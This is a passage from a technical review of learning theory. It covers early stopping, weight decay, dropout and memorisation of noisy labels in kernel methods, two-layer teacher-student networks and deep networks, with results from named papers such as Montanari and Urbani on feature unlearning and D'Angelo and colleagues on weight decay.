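In the table's example, no method could reach an error below 20.08 per cent. The tuned square loss gives an error 0.76 points higher, a far larger gap than the one between early stopping and the penalty. Changing the loss can close some of the gap to the lowest possible error. With the hinge loss and the best penalty, Farné and colleagues calculate an error of 20.94 per cent for a linear student, 20.68 per cent for the error-function kernel and 20.31 per cent for the ReLU kernel.

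With the hinge loss, no kernel is best at both generalising and remembering the random labels. The kernel that gives the lowest test error needs a positive penalty, which makes the student forget some random labels. Among students that remember them all, the lowest test error is slightly higher. Farné and colleagues found this by solving their equations numerically, since the hinge loss does not allow a formula for the best penalty.

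With random labels, the lowest possible error still falls in proportion to 1/α, at about 0.67/α for ε = 0.1, but Farné and colleagues prove that the error of kernel students with the square loss falls only as 1/√α. At 100 examples per dimension, the error is 3.1 per cent for the square loss, while the lowest possible is 0.67 per cent. They conjecture, from numerical evidence, that the hinge loss also has the 1/√α rate whenever ε is above zero, although it achieves 1/α when all the labels are clean.

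Aubin and colleagues constructed a loss and a penalty that attain the lowest possible error, which shows that a loss designed with knowledge of the noise could reach the fast rate. Such a student would be linear and could not remember the random labels. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network can learn the rule at the fast rate and also remember the random labels.

### What the threshold depends on

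The threshold is exact only when n and d grow together with α fixed. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová checked it using the full Gaussian kernel instead of the simplified K, mostly with 4,000-dimensional inputs. The average of 12 simulations followed the predicted curves for both errors. With large random starting coefficients, the student memorised the random labels long before its test error stopped improving. In another case, with more examples than dimensions, the best time to stop came while the student still misclassified many of the randomly labelled examples. The number of memorised labels is therefore a poor guide to when to stop.

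Keeping n proportional to d also explains why the second part of the kernel only memorises. There are about d² quadratic functions of the input, too many to learn from a few times d examples, so the student cannot use the kernel's non-linear part to learn a non-linear rule. With many more examples it could, but a single angle would then no longer describe the kernel. The teacher in this model is linear before the sign, so there is nothing non-linear to learn anyway.

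Boncoraglio and Zdeborová show that the threshold stays the same when the inputs have unequal variance in different directions, provided the variances are bounded and the teacher's direction is random and unrelated to them. The errors and the best stopping times do change. Their result excludes teachers that lie along particular high-variance directions and inputs in which a few directions hold much of the variance. In the earlier linear examples, these were the conditions under which early stopping clearly beat ridge regression, so the penalty's small advantage here may not carry over to them.

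The theorem also assumes the square loss and a kernel that stays fixed during training. The analysis was prompted by experiments in which image classifiers trained on partly random CIFAR10 labels memorised them with hardly any rise in test error, but a fixed kernel cannot explain how a network would arrive at a favourable angle. The training rule matters less, because if gradient flow acts directly on the coefficients c instead of on the predictions, the error curves change but the threshold stays the same.

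## Two-layer students: fresh examples and a fixed training set

Most of the students so far trained only the weights on fixed inputs or on fixed functions of the inputs. A two-layer network that also trains its first layer changes the functions themselves, which is called feature learning. The training loss is then no longer a quadratic function of the weights, so the spectral filters that explained ridge and early stopping do not apply. There is still an exact theory for students that train on each example only once, and an approximate one for students that train on a fixed set.

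The student has m hidden units. Unit i multiplies the d inputs by its own weights wᵢ, adds up the products and applies an activation function g. The student's output is a weighted sum over the units,

v₁·g(w₁·x/√d) + … + vₘ·g(wₘ·x/√d).

The teacher is a network of the same kind with k hidden units and weights w*₁ to w*ₖ, and its labels contain noise of variance σ². The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1.

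### Following the overlaps

Suppose that every training step uses a new example. A network with 784 inputs and three hidden units has 2,352 first-layer weights, but its excess risk depends on far fewer numbers. The sum that enters a hidden unit, w·x/√d, is Gaussian because the inputs are. The sums entering all the student's and teacher's units are therefore m + k correlated Gaussian numbers. Three sets of overlaps give their variances and correlations:

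- Rᵢₙ = wᵢ·w*ₙ/d, between student unit i and teacher unit n
- Qᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ/d, between student units i and j
- Tₙₗ = w*ₙ·w*ₗ/d, between teacher units n and l, which never changes

With three units in each network, only 15 overlaps change during training. Take one student unit and one teacher unit with the sigmoidal activation g(z) = erf(z/√2), a smooth step from −1 to 1. Their excess risk is

(2/π)·{arcsin[Q/(1 + Q)] + arcsin[T/(1 + T)] − 2·arcsin[R/√((1 + Q)(1 + T))]},

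which is zero when Q = R = T, that is, when the student's weights equal the teacher's.

The overlaps also determine their own rate of change. Let e be the teacher's noiseless output minus the student's, zᵢ the sum entering student unit i, and uₙ the sum entering teacher unit n. If the learning rate is η and all output weights stay at 1, then

dRᵢₙ/dα = η⟨e·g′(zᵢ)·uₙ⟩,
dQᵢⱼ/dα = η⟨e·[g′(zᵢ)zⱼ + g′(zⱼ)zᵢ]⟩ + η²⟨(e² + σ²)·g′(zᵢ)g′(zⱼ)⟩,

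where α is the number of examples seen per input dimension and the brackets are averages over new inputs. Single examples push the overlaps up and down at random, but these fluctuations average out when d is large. Label noise appears only in the last term, which lengthens the student's weights in random directions. This term remains even when the student matches the teacher and e is zero, so a student with a fixed learning rate always keeps some error.

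Physicists derived equations of this kind in 1995 without a full proof. Goldt, Advani and colleagues gave one in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019). They showed that, over any fixed training time, the average gap between the true and predicted overlaps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. The proof requires a smooth, bounded activation, so it covers sigmoidal units but not linear or ReLU ones.

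Saad and Solla, in *Learning with Noise and Regularizers in Multilayer Neural Networks*, followed a student with three units learning from a teacher with three perpendicular units. After a brief start, the overlaps hardly change for a long time. On this plateau the student units are almost identical, and each points equally towards all three teacher units. Without label noise, the excess risk on the plateau is 0.04, compared with 1 for a student that always outputs zero, so the student has already learned most of the function. To learn the rest, each student unit has to match a different teacher unit. The plateau ends when small differences between the student units' starting weights have grown large enough. A little label noise shortens the plateau, but a lot lengthens it.

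After specialisation, the excess risk settles at ησ²k/(√3·π) when the noise and the learning rate are small. This is proportional to η, so the way to reduce it is to lower the learning rate rather than stop training. A low rate makes the plateau very long, so Saad and Solla recommend a high rate until the units specialise and a falling rate afterwards. In their tests, the error fell fastest when the rate was proportional to one over the square root of the time since it began to fall. If the noise affects the teacher's hidden units instead of its output, some error remains even as the learning rate goes to zero.

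### Students with more units than the teacher

In linear regression, a student with spare weights could still do well if it started at zero or had a tuned penalty. Goldt and colleagues asked how spare hidden units affect a student that learns from fresh examples. If only the first layer trains and the activation is sigmoidal, the final excess risk for small η is

(ησ²/π)·(m − k + k/√3).

Each of k student units matches one teacher unit. The other m − k units have nothing to match, so their ideal weights are zero, but they still respond to label noise. A spare unit adds √3 times as much error as a matched one, because the sigmoidal curve is steepest at zero, which makes units with weights near zero the most sensitive to noise. With four teacher units, increasing the student from four units to eight multiplies its final error by 2.7.

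One could lower the learning rate for wider students, but they would then need more fresh examples to converge. Even with a rate of 1/m, the final error rises with width before it levels off.

Goldt and colleagues then trained both layers and tried other activation functions. The results differed greatly, although the training method and the data stayed the same.

| Hidden units | Layers trained | Final error as the student gets wider | Evidence |
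|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoidal | First | Rises | Calculation and simulation |
| Linear | First | Rises | Calculation and simulation |
| ReLU | First | Rises | Simulation |
| Sigmoidal | Both | Falls | Calculation and simulation |
| Linear or ReLU | Both | Stays the same | Simulation |
| Linear or ReLU | First, with output weights fixed at 1/m | Falls | Simulation |

When both layers of a sigmoidal student train, the spare units become useful. Several student units copy the same teacher unit, and their output weights add up to that unit's output weight. The student therefore averages several noisy estimates of each teacher unit, which partly cancels the noise. For a teacher with one unit, the final error is proportional to 1/m when the learning rate is small. Wide students do not always reach the low error that averaging allows, because their units can spread unevenly over the teacher's units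 and stay that way for a very long time.

Neither linear nor ReLU units specialise, and ReLU units share the teacher's units among themselves. This may be why training both layers does not make wider linear or ReLU students more accurate. A linear student computes a linear function however many hidden units it has, so one is enough and each extra unit only picks up noise. Fixing the output weights at 1/m helps because it reduces the effective learning rate. The weights reached this way would also be a fixed point when both layers are trained, but training from small random weights did not find them.

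### Weight decay and dropout on fresh examples

Goldt and colleagues found no case in which weight decay lowered the final error of a student with spare units, even though it seems a natural remedy for the noise those units fit. In their example, with four teacher units, 784 inputs, η = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, the error rose steadily as the decay got stronger. Saad and Solla had also found no benefit, either with noisy labels or with spare units. They suggest that a penalty works by reshaping the error on a finite training set. With fresh examples there is no such set to overfit, so the penalty only pulls the student away from the teacher.

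For a single linear unit one can calculate the effect exactly. If the teacher's weights have an average square of 1, the final excess risk with weight decay of strength λ is

[ησ² + 2λ²/(1 + λ)]/(2 + 2λ − η).

A very small λ does lower the error, but at η = 0.1 and σ = 0.01 the reduction is about a millionth of the error, too small to detect in a simulation. At η = 1 and σ² = 0.2, the best λ reduces the error by 9 per cent, while halving the learning rate reduces it by two thirds.

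Weight decay can also do serious damage in a network with several units. Saad and Rattray (1998), in *Learning with regularizers in multilayer neural networks*, analysed a student and a teacher with three units each, with η = 0.2 and no label noise. Weight decay makes the student units more alike, so they take longer to specialise. With λ = 0.025 the student does specialise, but its excess risk ends at 0.034, compared with 0.04 on the plateau and zero without weight decay. With λ = 0.035 the student never leaves the plateau. The largest λ at which the student still specialises is about 0.03 here and becomes smaller as the number of units grows.

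Saad and Rattray also calculated the weight decay schedule that gives the lowest error at the end of a set training period. At small learning rates, the best weight decay during the plateau was close to zero or negative. At large learning rates, near the best constant learning rate, a positive weight decay considerably shortened the plateau. Once the units began to specialise, the best weight decay dropped to zero. The schedule saves training time, but with noisy labels it does not lower the error the student eventually reaches.

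Dropout is another common way to limit overfitting. It randomly switches off hidden units during training, then uses the full network, with its output scaled down to compensate, to make predictions. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) adds dropout to the equations for the overlaps. With two student units, one teacher unit, σ = 0.3 and η = 1, keeping each unit active 68 per cent of the time gave a clearly lower error than no dropout.

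Both student units approach the teacher's weights, but each also picks up a random error. Without dropout, they train on the same noisy labels, so their errors are similar and add up. Dropout often makes them train on different examples, so the errors partly cancel, but each unit also gets fewer updates and aligns with the teacher more slowly.

Early in training, the best probability of keeping a unit active is

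12k / {3kη + 9ησ² + √[3η(k + 3σ²)·(k(32(m − 1) + 3η) + 9ησ²)]},

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. For the example with two student units it is 0.91 without label noise, 0.77 at σ = 0.3 and 0.34 at σ = 1. With five student units and σ = 0.3 it is 0.46. If the learning rate falls from 1 to 0.1 in the example with two units, the best choice is no dropout at all. At this stage, dropout and a lower learning rate are two remedies for the same error.

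Too much dropout, like too much weight decay, can prevent the student's units from ever specialising. Mori and Mignacco find that this happens if the units are active too rarely, when student and teacher have the same number of units and the learning rate is small.

Mignacco and Mori (2025) then looked for the best dropout schedule in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, combining the equations for the overlaps with control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time. The best schedule starts without dropout, while the student is quickly aligning with the teacher. Dropout then increases gradually, starting sooner and rising faster when the labels are noisier. This is the reverse of Saad and Rattray's schedule for weight decay, which acts early and then stops. Weight decay helped the units to separate, whereas dropout reduces the noise they share.

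Mignacco and Mori kept weight decay constant during training, but one of their cases shows that its strength can change the best order of training examples. A one-layer student learned to classify examples in which half the inputs were irrelevant, and an example was hard when those inputs varied a lot. At a constant learning rate and without weight decay, the best order was easy examples, then hard ones, then easy ones again. The easy examples helped keep the weights on the irrelevant inputs small. Strong weight decay keeps those weights small anyway, and with it the best order was to present all the hard examples first.

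### Simulations with a fixed training set

When the student reuses its examples, the simple equations for the overlaps no longer hold. Xiong and Saad used a method from statistical physics to derive equations for this case in *Noise, Regularizers and Unrealizable Scenarios in On-line Learning From Restricted Training Sets*. In 2019, Goldt and colleagues still considered a complete treatment an open problem and used simulations.

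Goldt and colleagues trained students with 784 inputs on either 4 or 50 examples per input dimension, that is, 3,136 or 39,200 examples. The teacher had four hidden units, only the student's first layer was trained, and the label noise was small. With the larger set, sigmoidal and ReLU students did best with four units, as they had on fresh examples. With the smaller set, they did best with more units than the teacher. A student with four units has as many first-layer weights as the smaller set has examples. In linear regression, an unpenalised student does worst at this ratio, so the wider students may have done better because they were past a similar peak in error, though the paper did not test this explanation. Linear students did best with one hidden unit at both set sizes.

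Goldt and colleagues also recorded the lowest error that each student reached during training, which is what ideal early stopping would achieve. Sigmoidal students overtrained noticeably, while ReLU students overtrained little or not at all. Early stopping reduced the harm from overtraining in a given student, but it did not change which width was best or make up for a badly chosen width. The gain would be somewhat smaller in practice, because nobody can observe the exact error and stop at its minimum.

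### Learning the features first and the noise later

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, developed a theory of repeated training on the same examples. Their student averages its hidden units,

output = (1/m)·[a₁·g(w₁·x) + … + aₘ·g(wₘ·x)],

where each wᵢ always has length 1, so that training can only rotate it. All output weights aᵢ start at the same value a₀, and the first-layer weights start in random directions. The teacher's label is φ(u·x) plus noise, where u is one fixed direction and φ is a non-linear function. The student therefore has to discover u. Both layers train by gradient flow on the whole training set, without a penalty. The sample ratio is now α = n/(md), the number of examples per first-layer weight.

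Montanari and Urbani follow the training with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the interactions among a huge number of variables with their average effect on a single typical variable. Because the student reuses its examples, this effect includes a memory: how the training set pushes a weight depends on how the student has already adapted to the same examples. The theory therefore needs the overlaps between weights at two different times, not only at the present moment. Since all hidden units start alike, four functions of time describe the whole process: the output weight, the overlap of a unit with u, the overlap of a unit with its own earlier weights, and the overlap between two different units.

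Solving these equations is still hard, so Montanari and Urbani make an approximation. They replace the student's error on each training example, which is a random function of the student's weights, with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and correlations. The theory is exact for this substitute in the limit of large n and d.

When the output weights start at a size that does not depend on m, training goes through three periods. In the feature-learning period, the hidden units turn towards u, the training error and the error on new data fall together, and the output weights stay small. This period lasts equally long for all wide students. If the teacher's function φ matches the student's activation, the excess risk of a very wide student falls almost to zero.

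A long flat period follows, in which the output weights slowly grow. The training error falls a little, but the error on new data stays roughly constant.

At times of order m, the width, the student begins to overfit the label noise, and its training error eventually reaches zero. At the same time, it loses what it had learned, because the overlap between its units and u shrinks to order 1/√m. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. The error on new data rises to the level of a student with a fixed kernel.

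Overfitting takes so long because the output weights must first grow large. A theorem published by Peter Bartlett in 1996 limits how closely a network of this kind can fit random labels, and the limit is proportional to the average size of the output weights divided by √(αm). To fit noise with standard deviation σ, the output weights must therefore grow to the order of σ√m, which takes longer as the width m increases.

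This is clearest when the labels are pure noise. The output weights then eventually grow in proportion to t/√m, so they reach order √m at a time of order m. All other quantities adjust much faster, so at any moment the training error is close to what it would be if the output weights had been fixed at their current size from the beginning. In simulations with actual networks of different widths, the growth curves nearly coincided when time was divided by m and the output weights by √m.

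Wider students thus overfit later when α is held constant. Under this condition, a student that is twice as wide also has twice as many examples, so the result does not show that widening a network on the same data will delay overfitting.

### The scale of the starting weights

The feature-learning period depends on small output weights at the start. If they instead start at γ√m, where γ does not depend on the width, tiny rotations of the hidden units change the output a great deal. The student learns the best linear approximation of the teacher in a time of order 1/m, then stops improving. The hidden units later rotate substantially, but at right angles to u, so they fit noise and learn nothing more about the teacher.

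In one of Montanari and Urbani's examples, the teacher's output has variance 1.4 if its function matches the student's activation. A linear function of the input accounts for 0.9 of this and a quadratic one for 0.5. A student that starts with large output weights learns only the linear part and has an excess risk of 0.5 + 0.5γ², where the second term comes from its own random features. A very wide student that starts with small output weights learns both parts, and its excess risk is close to zero.

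If γ starts above a threshold, the student fits every label early, in a time that does not grow with m, without changing its output weights. If γ starts below the threshold, the output weights have to grow until they reach it, which again takes a time of order m, and the error on new data rises in the meantime. In the example, the excess risk then ends between 0.5 and 0.8. A student that begins with small output weights and trains until it fits every label appears to end with output weights close to the same threshold.

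Early stopping works far better when the output weights start small. The student should stop after it has learned the features and before the output weights reach the order of √m. The error hardly changes in between, so the exact time does not matter much, and this safe window gets longer as the width and the training set grow together. In the linear model, by contrast, a student with one example per weight had a fairly narrow range of good stopping times. When the output weights start large, stopping early can still avoid fitting some of the noise, but the student will not have learned the features.

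If overfitting requires large output weights, an explicit penalty or cap on those weights should also prevent it, without the need to stop training at the right time. When Montanari and Urbani held the output weights fixed below the threshold, students trained on pure noise could not fit it completely. They did not study a penalty, so it is unknown how well one would preserve the learned features.

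Only part of this account has been proved. For the original network, without the Gaussian approximation, Montanari and Urbani prove that the output weights grow no faster than in proportion to time. For bounded activations, the gap between test and training error is therefore at most of order (1 + t)²/√m, which is small when t is well below m^(1/4). They also prove that the simple equations of the feature-learning period are accurate up to a time of order (log m)^(1/3). For a student with 10,000 hidden units, the bound on the gap is small only when t is well below 10, whereas overfitting is predicted to begin at a time of order 10,000.

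The claims that overfitting begins at times of order m and that the student then unlearns its features rely on the Gaussian approximation, an expansion for large m and numerical solutions of the equations. Stochastic gradient descent on actual networks with 200 inputs gave similar curves. Montanari and Urbani could not determine from their numerical solutions exactly how long the overfitting takes once it begins. They expect the same pattern for teachers that depend on several directions, but the time needed to learn the features may then grow with the logarithm of d.

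### When generalisation comes late

In some experiments the order is reversed, and the student fits its training set long before it does well on new data. Power and colleagues described this in 2022 in small networks that learned arithmetic operations, and called it grokking. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) attribute the delay to a weak penalty. At first the training loss has a much larger slope than the penalty, so the student moves to a nearby solution that fits the labels. There the slope of the loss is almost zero, so the student slowly moves towards the solution that the penalty favours.

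They prove that, for a small penalty strength λ and a small learning rate η, this second movement takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). The theorem requires the training loss near the starting point to slope steeply enough to lead to a perfect fit. It covers many kinds of penalty but guarantees only that the penalty term gets close to its minimum. The student does well on new data only if the solution with the smallest penalty is also close to the teacher.

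Linear regression with fewer examples than weights shows why this condition matters. In the directions without data, weight decay erases the starting weights at a rate of only λ. If the random starting weights have squared size q² and the teacher has squared size r², the error from these directions at time t is

(1 − α)·[r² + q²·exp(−2λt)].

With 30 examples, 100 weights, r² = 1 and q² = 100, the generalisation error falls from 71 to 0.7. The fall comes long after the student has fitted its training set, and it happens only because the student loses the effect of its starting weights, without learning anything more about the teacher.

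Notsawo and colleagues observed such a late drop in simulations and called it "grokking without understanding". They took the phrase from a 2024 paper by Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai, who had shown the effect in linear classification.

A different penalty, on the absolute values of the weights, can produce real learning in the same situation. Notsawo and colleagues gave a student 30 examples from a linear teacher with 100 weights, only five of them non-zero, which suits this penalty. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.00001, the training error dropped first, and after a long delay the student recovered the teacher's weights almost exactly. The delay was inversely proportional to ηλ and the remaining error was directly proportional to it, so a penalty ten times weaker gave a tenth of the error but took about ten times as long. With a penalty that was too strong, the student settled early at a worse solution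 or failed to fit the labels at all.

The student also does not need the absolute-value penalty if it represents each weight as a product of two or more adjustable numbers, because gradient descent from small starting values then favours sparse solutions. When such a student started from large values with a little ordinary weight decay, it generalised late, which weight decay could not achieve in the plain linear model.

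Two-layer ReLU students behaved in the same way when they learned from two-layer ReLU teachers. Notsawo and colleagues trained them with weight decay, an absolute-value penalty or a penalty that favours low-rank weight matrices. In each case, students took longer to go from fitting the training set to doing well on new data when the product of learning rate and penalty strength was smaller. A penalty on the difference between the student's and the teacher's slopes at the training inputs had a similar effect. These experiments support the scaling of the delay in networks that learn features, but they do not give formulas for the error.

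Late generalisation and feature unlearning have opposite implications for how long to train. Montanari and Urbani's student has no penalty, so nothing restores the features once it starts to fit the noise, and its training should stop early. A student with a weak penalty that suits the teacher should keep training. Stopping it because the error on new data has not improved for a while leaves it with a solution that only fits the training set. A stronger penalty shortens the wait but makes the final error larger. Notsawo and colleagues also found that the total size of the weights does not predict how much longer to wait. It often falls when weight decay causes the late improvement, but with other penalties it can grow while the student is learning to generalise.

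## What the solvable models miss about deep networks

Most of the students so far had one or two layers and learned from Gaussian inputs by plain gradient descent on the square loss. Networks that classify photographs or predict text differ in all of these ways. In more realistic settings, the ratio of examples to parameters still matters, and ridge regression on real images behaves much as the theory predicts. But weight decay in a deep network often has a different effect from a ridge penalty.

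### More layers and non-linear units

Advani and Saxe first added depth alone, using deep linear networks. These multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn, with no non-linear step between them. They still compute a linear function, but their training equations are non-linear. For networks with a single output that start from small random weights, Advani and Saxe showed that the weights along each direction of the data follow almost the same equation as in the one-layer model, except that a shared factor multiplies the learning speed in all directions. This factor starts small and grows as the network learns, so training is slow at first. The network still learns strong directions first, and the weights along directions without data never change, so early stopping should work about as well as in a shallow network.

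In simulations of ReLU networks, the teacher had 15 inputs and 30 hidden units, its signal was as strong as the label noise, and the student trained on 300 examples. When only the student's output weights were trained, overtraining was worst with about 300 hidden units, or one trainable weight per example. When both layers were trained, it was worst with about 19 hidden units, which again gives roughly 300 weights. Overtraining in the linear model is also worst at one trainable weight per example.

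Making the student larger did no harm if training stopped at the right time. With a fixed first layer, the best student was the largest one tried, with 16,326 hidden units. When both layers were trained, a student with 34,430 hidden units did well. Without early stopping, the best students had about 60 hidden units with a fixed first layer and 5 when both layers were trained.

The linear model was wrong about the height of the error peak. Its error grows without limit at one weight per example, as did the error of students with a fixed first layer, but the error seemed to level off when both layers were trained. Advani and Saxe also trained two-layer networks to tell handwritten 7s from 9s, using 1,024 MNIST images. They saw the same pattern with a weaker peak, which they attributed mainly to shorter training (5,000 passes over the data instead of tens of thousands).

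### Gaussian theory on real images

Real images are not Gaussian, but a Gaussian model may still predict how well a student learns from them. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, tested this with a model in which teacher and student see different features of the same input. The features are Gaussian and can have any covariance, and training changes only the student's last layer.

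To apply the model, they took all 70,000 images of MNIST, or of Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. They then computed the covariance of the student's features, the average squared label, and the average product of the label with each feature. The ridge formulas depend on the teacher only through the last two quantities, so their predictions are the same for every linear teacher that reproduces all the labels, and there is no need to choose one.

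For ridge regression on the task of telling odd digits from even ones, the theory matched the measured error at each training-set size, including the peak of double descent, whether the student used raw pixels, random features or a fixed set of image filters. It also worked for telling clothes worn above the waist from those worn below it, using features from a network that had already trained on the whole collection. That training reduced the number of independent directions in the features from 2,352 to 380. The theory works well for such learned features once they are given, but it does not predict which features a network will learn.

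Loureiro and colleagues attribute the model's success to the error of ridge regression depending on the inputs only through covariances, which random matrix theory shows behave alike for many kinds of data. The model's predictions matched the error on real images less well as the training set approached the full 70,000 images. At that size, the model's student can recover the teacher exactly and reach zero error, whereas the error on real images stays above zero.

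For the same Fashion-MNIST features, the theory wrongly predicted the share of misclassified images, because this share depends on the whole distribution of the student's outputs and not just on its variance. The theory also failed for logistic regression trained to tell animals from other objects in CIFAR10 photographs. It worked on artificial pictures that one neural network had generated to look like CIFAR10 and another had labelled. With the real photographs, the student's outputs contained extreme values that the Gaussian model did not predict.

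The formulas for the best ridge penalty are therefore more reliable than the results on classification error. The kernel threshold for random labels is a result on classification error, so one can't expect its exact value to hold for photographs.

### Test error that falls twice

In the linear model with equal-variance inputs, the test error of an unpenalised student falls and then rises during training. In 2020, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues reported in *Deep Double Descent* that the test error of deep networks can fall, rise and then fall again. They suggested that training for longer has an effect like enlarging the model, so either can take a network through the double-descent peak. Heckel and Yilmaz soon offered a different explanation, that the curve is the sum of two curves that each fall and then rise, with their lowest points at different times.

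Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, reproduced epoch-wise double descent in a linear teacher-student model in which some features are much faster to learn than others. The student begins to overfit the fast features while it is still learning the slow ones. They used the replica method to derive the error at every training time, and found similar error curves in deep networks.

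The spectral filter for early stopping is enough to show how this happens. Suppose the data have 100 directions of strength 1 and 10 directions of strength 0.01. Before training, the fast group contributes 1 to the excess risk and the slow group 2. Fully fitted noise contributes 1 in the fast group and 0.1 in the slow one. The excess risk is then

exp(−2t) + [1 − exp(−t)]² + 2·exp(−0.02t) + 0.1·[1 − exp(−0.01t)]².

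The excess risk falls from 3 to 2.47 at t = 0.7, rises to 2.81 at t = 4, and falls to 1.10 by t = 300. Stopping when it first starts to rise leaves more than twice the excess risk of training until t = 300. Training indefinitely isn't ideal either. If the slow directions learned about 440 times faster, the fast and slow directions would both reach their best point at t = 0.7, and the excess risk would be 0.60.

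A rising test error is therefore weak evidence that training has gone on too long, unless we know that nothing useful remains to be learned. Linear theory allows the error to fall again later, but only if the inputs have unequal variance, which the simplest models leave out.

### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars

The most direct test of early stopping on a deep network comes from *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová took 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs from CIFAR10 with their correct labels, and added 1,400 automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. The automobiles made up one fifth of the 7,000 training images. They measured the network's test error on 2,000 new cats and dogs, and the share of automobiles it had not yet memorised.

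Boncoraglio and Zdeborová compared convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. One had fixed random filters and trained only its output weights. The others trained all their weights and had two, four or six layers, or were residual networks with nominal depths of 16 and 28, in which shortcuts let the signal bypass some layers. Each design came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trainable parameters per image. They trained the full networks with the square loss for 1,500 passes over the data, without weight decay or altered copies of the images, and averaged about 30 runs of each.

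The fixed-feature network and the smaller or shallower ones got worse at recognising new cats and dogs as they memorised the automobiles, but the larger, deeper networks hardly got worse. Their test error was lowest after they had memorised every automobile, so stopping early would have had almost no benefit.

In Advani and Saxe's linear analysis, size alone protects against overtraining, but size was not enough in these experiments. In a version with random labels on some of the cats and dogs instead of automobiles, the two-layer network still deteriorated more than the deeper ones at 10 and 100 parameters per image. This agrees with the theory that two-layer students lose their learned features once they fit the noise. No solvable model yet explains why deeper networks deteriorate less.

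Boncoraglio and Zdeborová then varied the training recipe:

- With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, randomly shifted and mirrored images and a falling learning rate, five architectures of about 2.7 million parameters each memorised all the automobiles. Their test error stayed close to its lowest value for up to 2,000 passes.
- Changing the learning rate, the batch size or the optimiser altered the gap between final and best test error, but the gap stayed smaller for large deep networks.
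- For a residual network, they varied the training set from 1,536 to 9,216 images and the share of random labels from 0 to 80 per cent. The final error depended strongly on both. Whenever there were random labels the network memorised them all, and its test error still levelled off near its minimum.

The controls make it unlikely that the result depends on one training recipe, and the main experiments used no weight decay, so a weight penalty does not explain it either. However, all runs in the main experiment used the same 7,000 images, so the averages cover different starting weights and batch orders but not different data. The training loss was also still above zero after 1,500 passes, so the experiment does not cover full interpolation, where the outputs equal the labels exactly. A network can classify every automobile according to its random label long before it reaches that point.

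Kernel students trained on 3,072 similar images needed early stopping at some kernel widths but not at others, and a kernel that didn't need it was not always the most accurate.

### Weight decay as a way to set the learning rate

Those networks needed no explicit penalty, yet almost everyone who trains deep networks uses weight decay. In linear regression, weight decay limits how much of the noise the student can fit, but its effect is different in most deep networks because they contain normalisation layers. Batch normalisation, for instance, rescales the inputs to each unit to a standard mean and variance, so doubling all the weights feeding into such a layer leaves the network's output unchanged.

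In a network with batch or weight normalisation, a penalty on the size of the normalised weights cannot rule out any function, because the network can shrink those weights almost to zero and still compute the same function. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that the penalty has no regularising effect in this case and instead influences the effective learning rate.

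The argument takes a few lines. Let w be the weights of a normalised layer, ‖w‖ their length and η the learning rate. Only the direction of w affects the output. Because the output ignores length, the slope of the loss is perpendicular to w, and doubling w halves it. If g is the size of the slope for weights of length 1, a training step turns the direction of w by about

(η/‖w‖²)·g.

The quantity η/‖w‖² is the effective learning rate, so halving the length of the weights makes it four times as large. Without weight decay, each step at right angles to w makes w a little longer, and the effective learning rate falls. Weight decay of strength λ shortens the weights again. The two effects balance when

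η/‖w‖² = √(2ηλ)/g.

In this balance, the speed of learning depends on the weight decay λ and the learning rate η only through their product ηλ, so doubling either has the same effect.

The experiments in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) support this account. In a 32-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100 without weight decay, the effective learning rate of the first layer fell tenfold over the first 50 passes through the training data. With weight decay, it stayed roughly constant between the scheduled drops. The schedule of effective learning rates explained nearly all of weight decay's benefit on new images.

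A similar effect appears in networks that are not fully normalised. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained an 18-layer residual network with large and small initial learning rates, then lowered the rate for all runs. Runs with the same weight decay ended with the same training loss and weight size, and so the same penalised objective, but those that started with a large learning rate had lower test error. This cannot happen in ridge regression, because its objective has only one minimum.

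D'Angelo and colleagues offer an explanation of how weight decay affects networks trained for many passes over the data. Once a classifier gets every training example right, it can lower the cross-entropy further by making its weights larger. As the loss approaches zero, so does the random variation between batches. Weight decay limits the growth of the weights, which stops the loss and the randomness from vanishing. They conjecture that the randomness leads the network towards solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. The sensitivity they measured fell steadily as ηλ increased. On Tiny-ImageNet, a small collection of photographs, the test error was lowest when ηλ was about 0.005, whether they changed the learning rate η or the weight decay λ. This is good evidence that the product matters, but the explanation remains a conjecture.

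### Why Adam's weight decay is not a ridge penalty

Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides the slope for each weight by a running estimate of that slope's usual size. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's slope as well, so weights with large slopes shrink less than others. In 2019 Loshchilov and Hutter proposed AdamW, a variant that shrinks the weights in a separate step. The two versions are the same with plain gradient descent, but not with Adam.

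AdamW does not amount to ridge regression either. D'Angelo and colleagues approximate Adam by a method that uses only the sign of each slope. For a single weight w with least-squares value m, it gives

dw/dt = −sign(w − m) − λw.

Starting from zero, the weight moves to m if m is smaller than 1/λ in size, and otherwise stops at 1/λ. With the common setting λ = 0.1, the limit is 10, which few weights would reach. In a direction of strength 0.1, a ridge penalty of 0.1 would recover only half of m, whereas the sign method recovers all of it. With small batches the sign is often wrong, which brings back some shrinkage, by an amount that depends on the randomness of the batches. The formula for the best ridge penalty therefore gives no usable value of λ for AdamW.

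### Language models that read their data once

A language model that sees each text only once is close to a student trained on fresh examples, which cannot overtrain. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model in nearly one pass over a collection of web text and found almost the same loss on training text and new text, even without weight decay. Weight decay nevertheless lowered the training loss, a benefit it did not bring in the solvable models with fresh examples.

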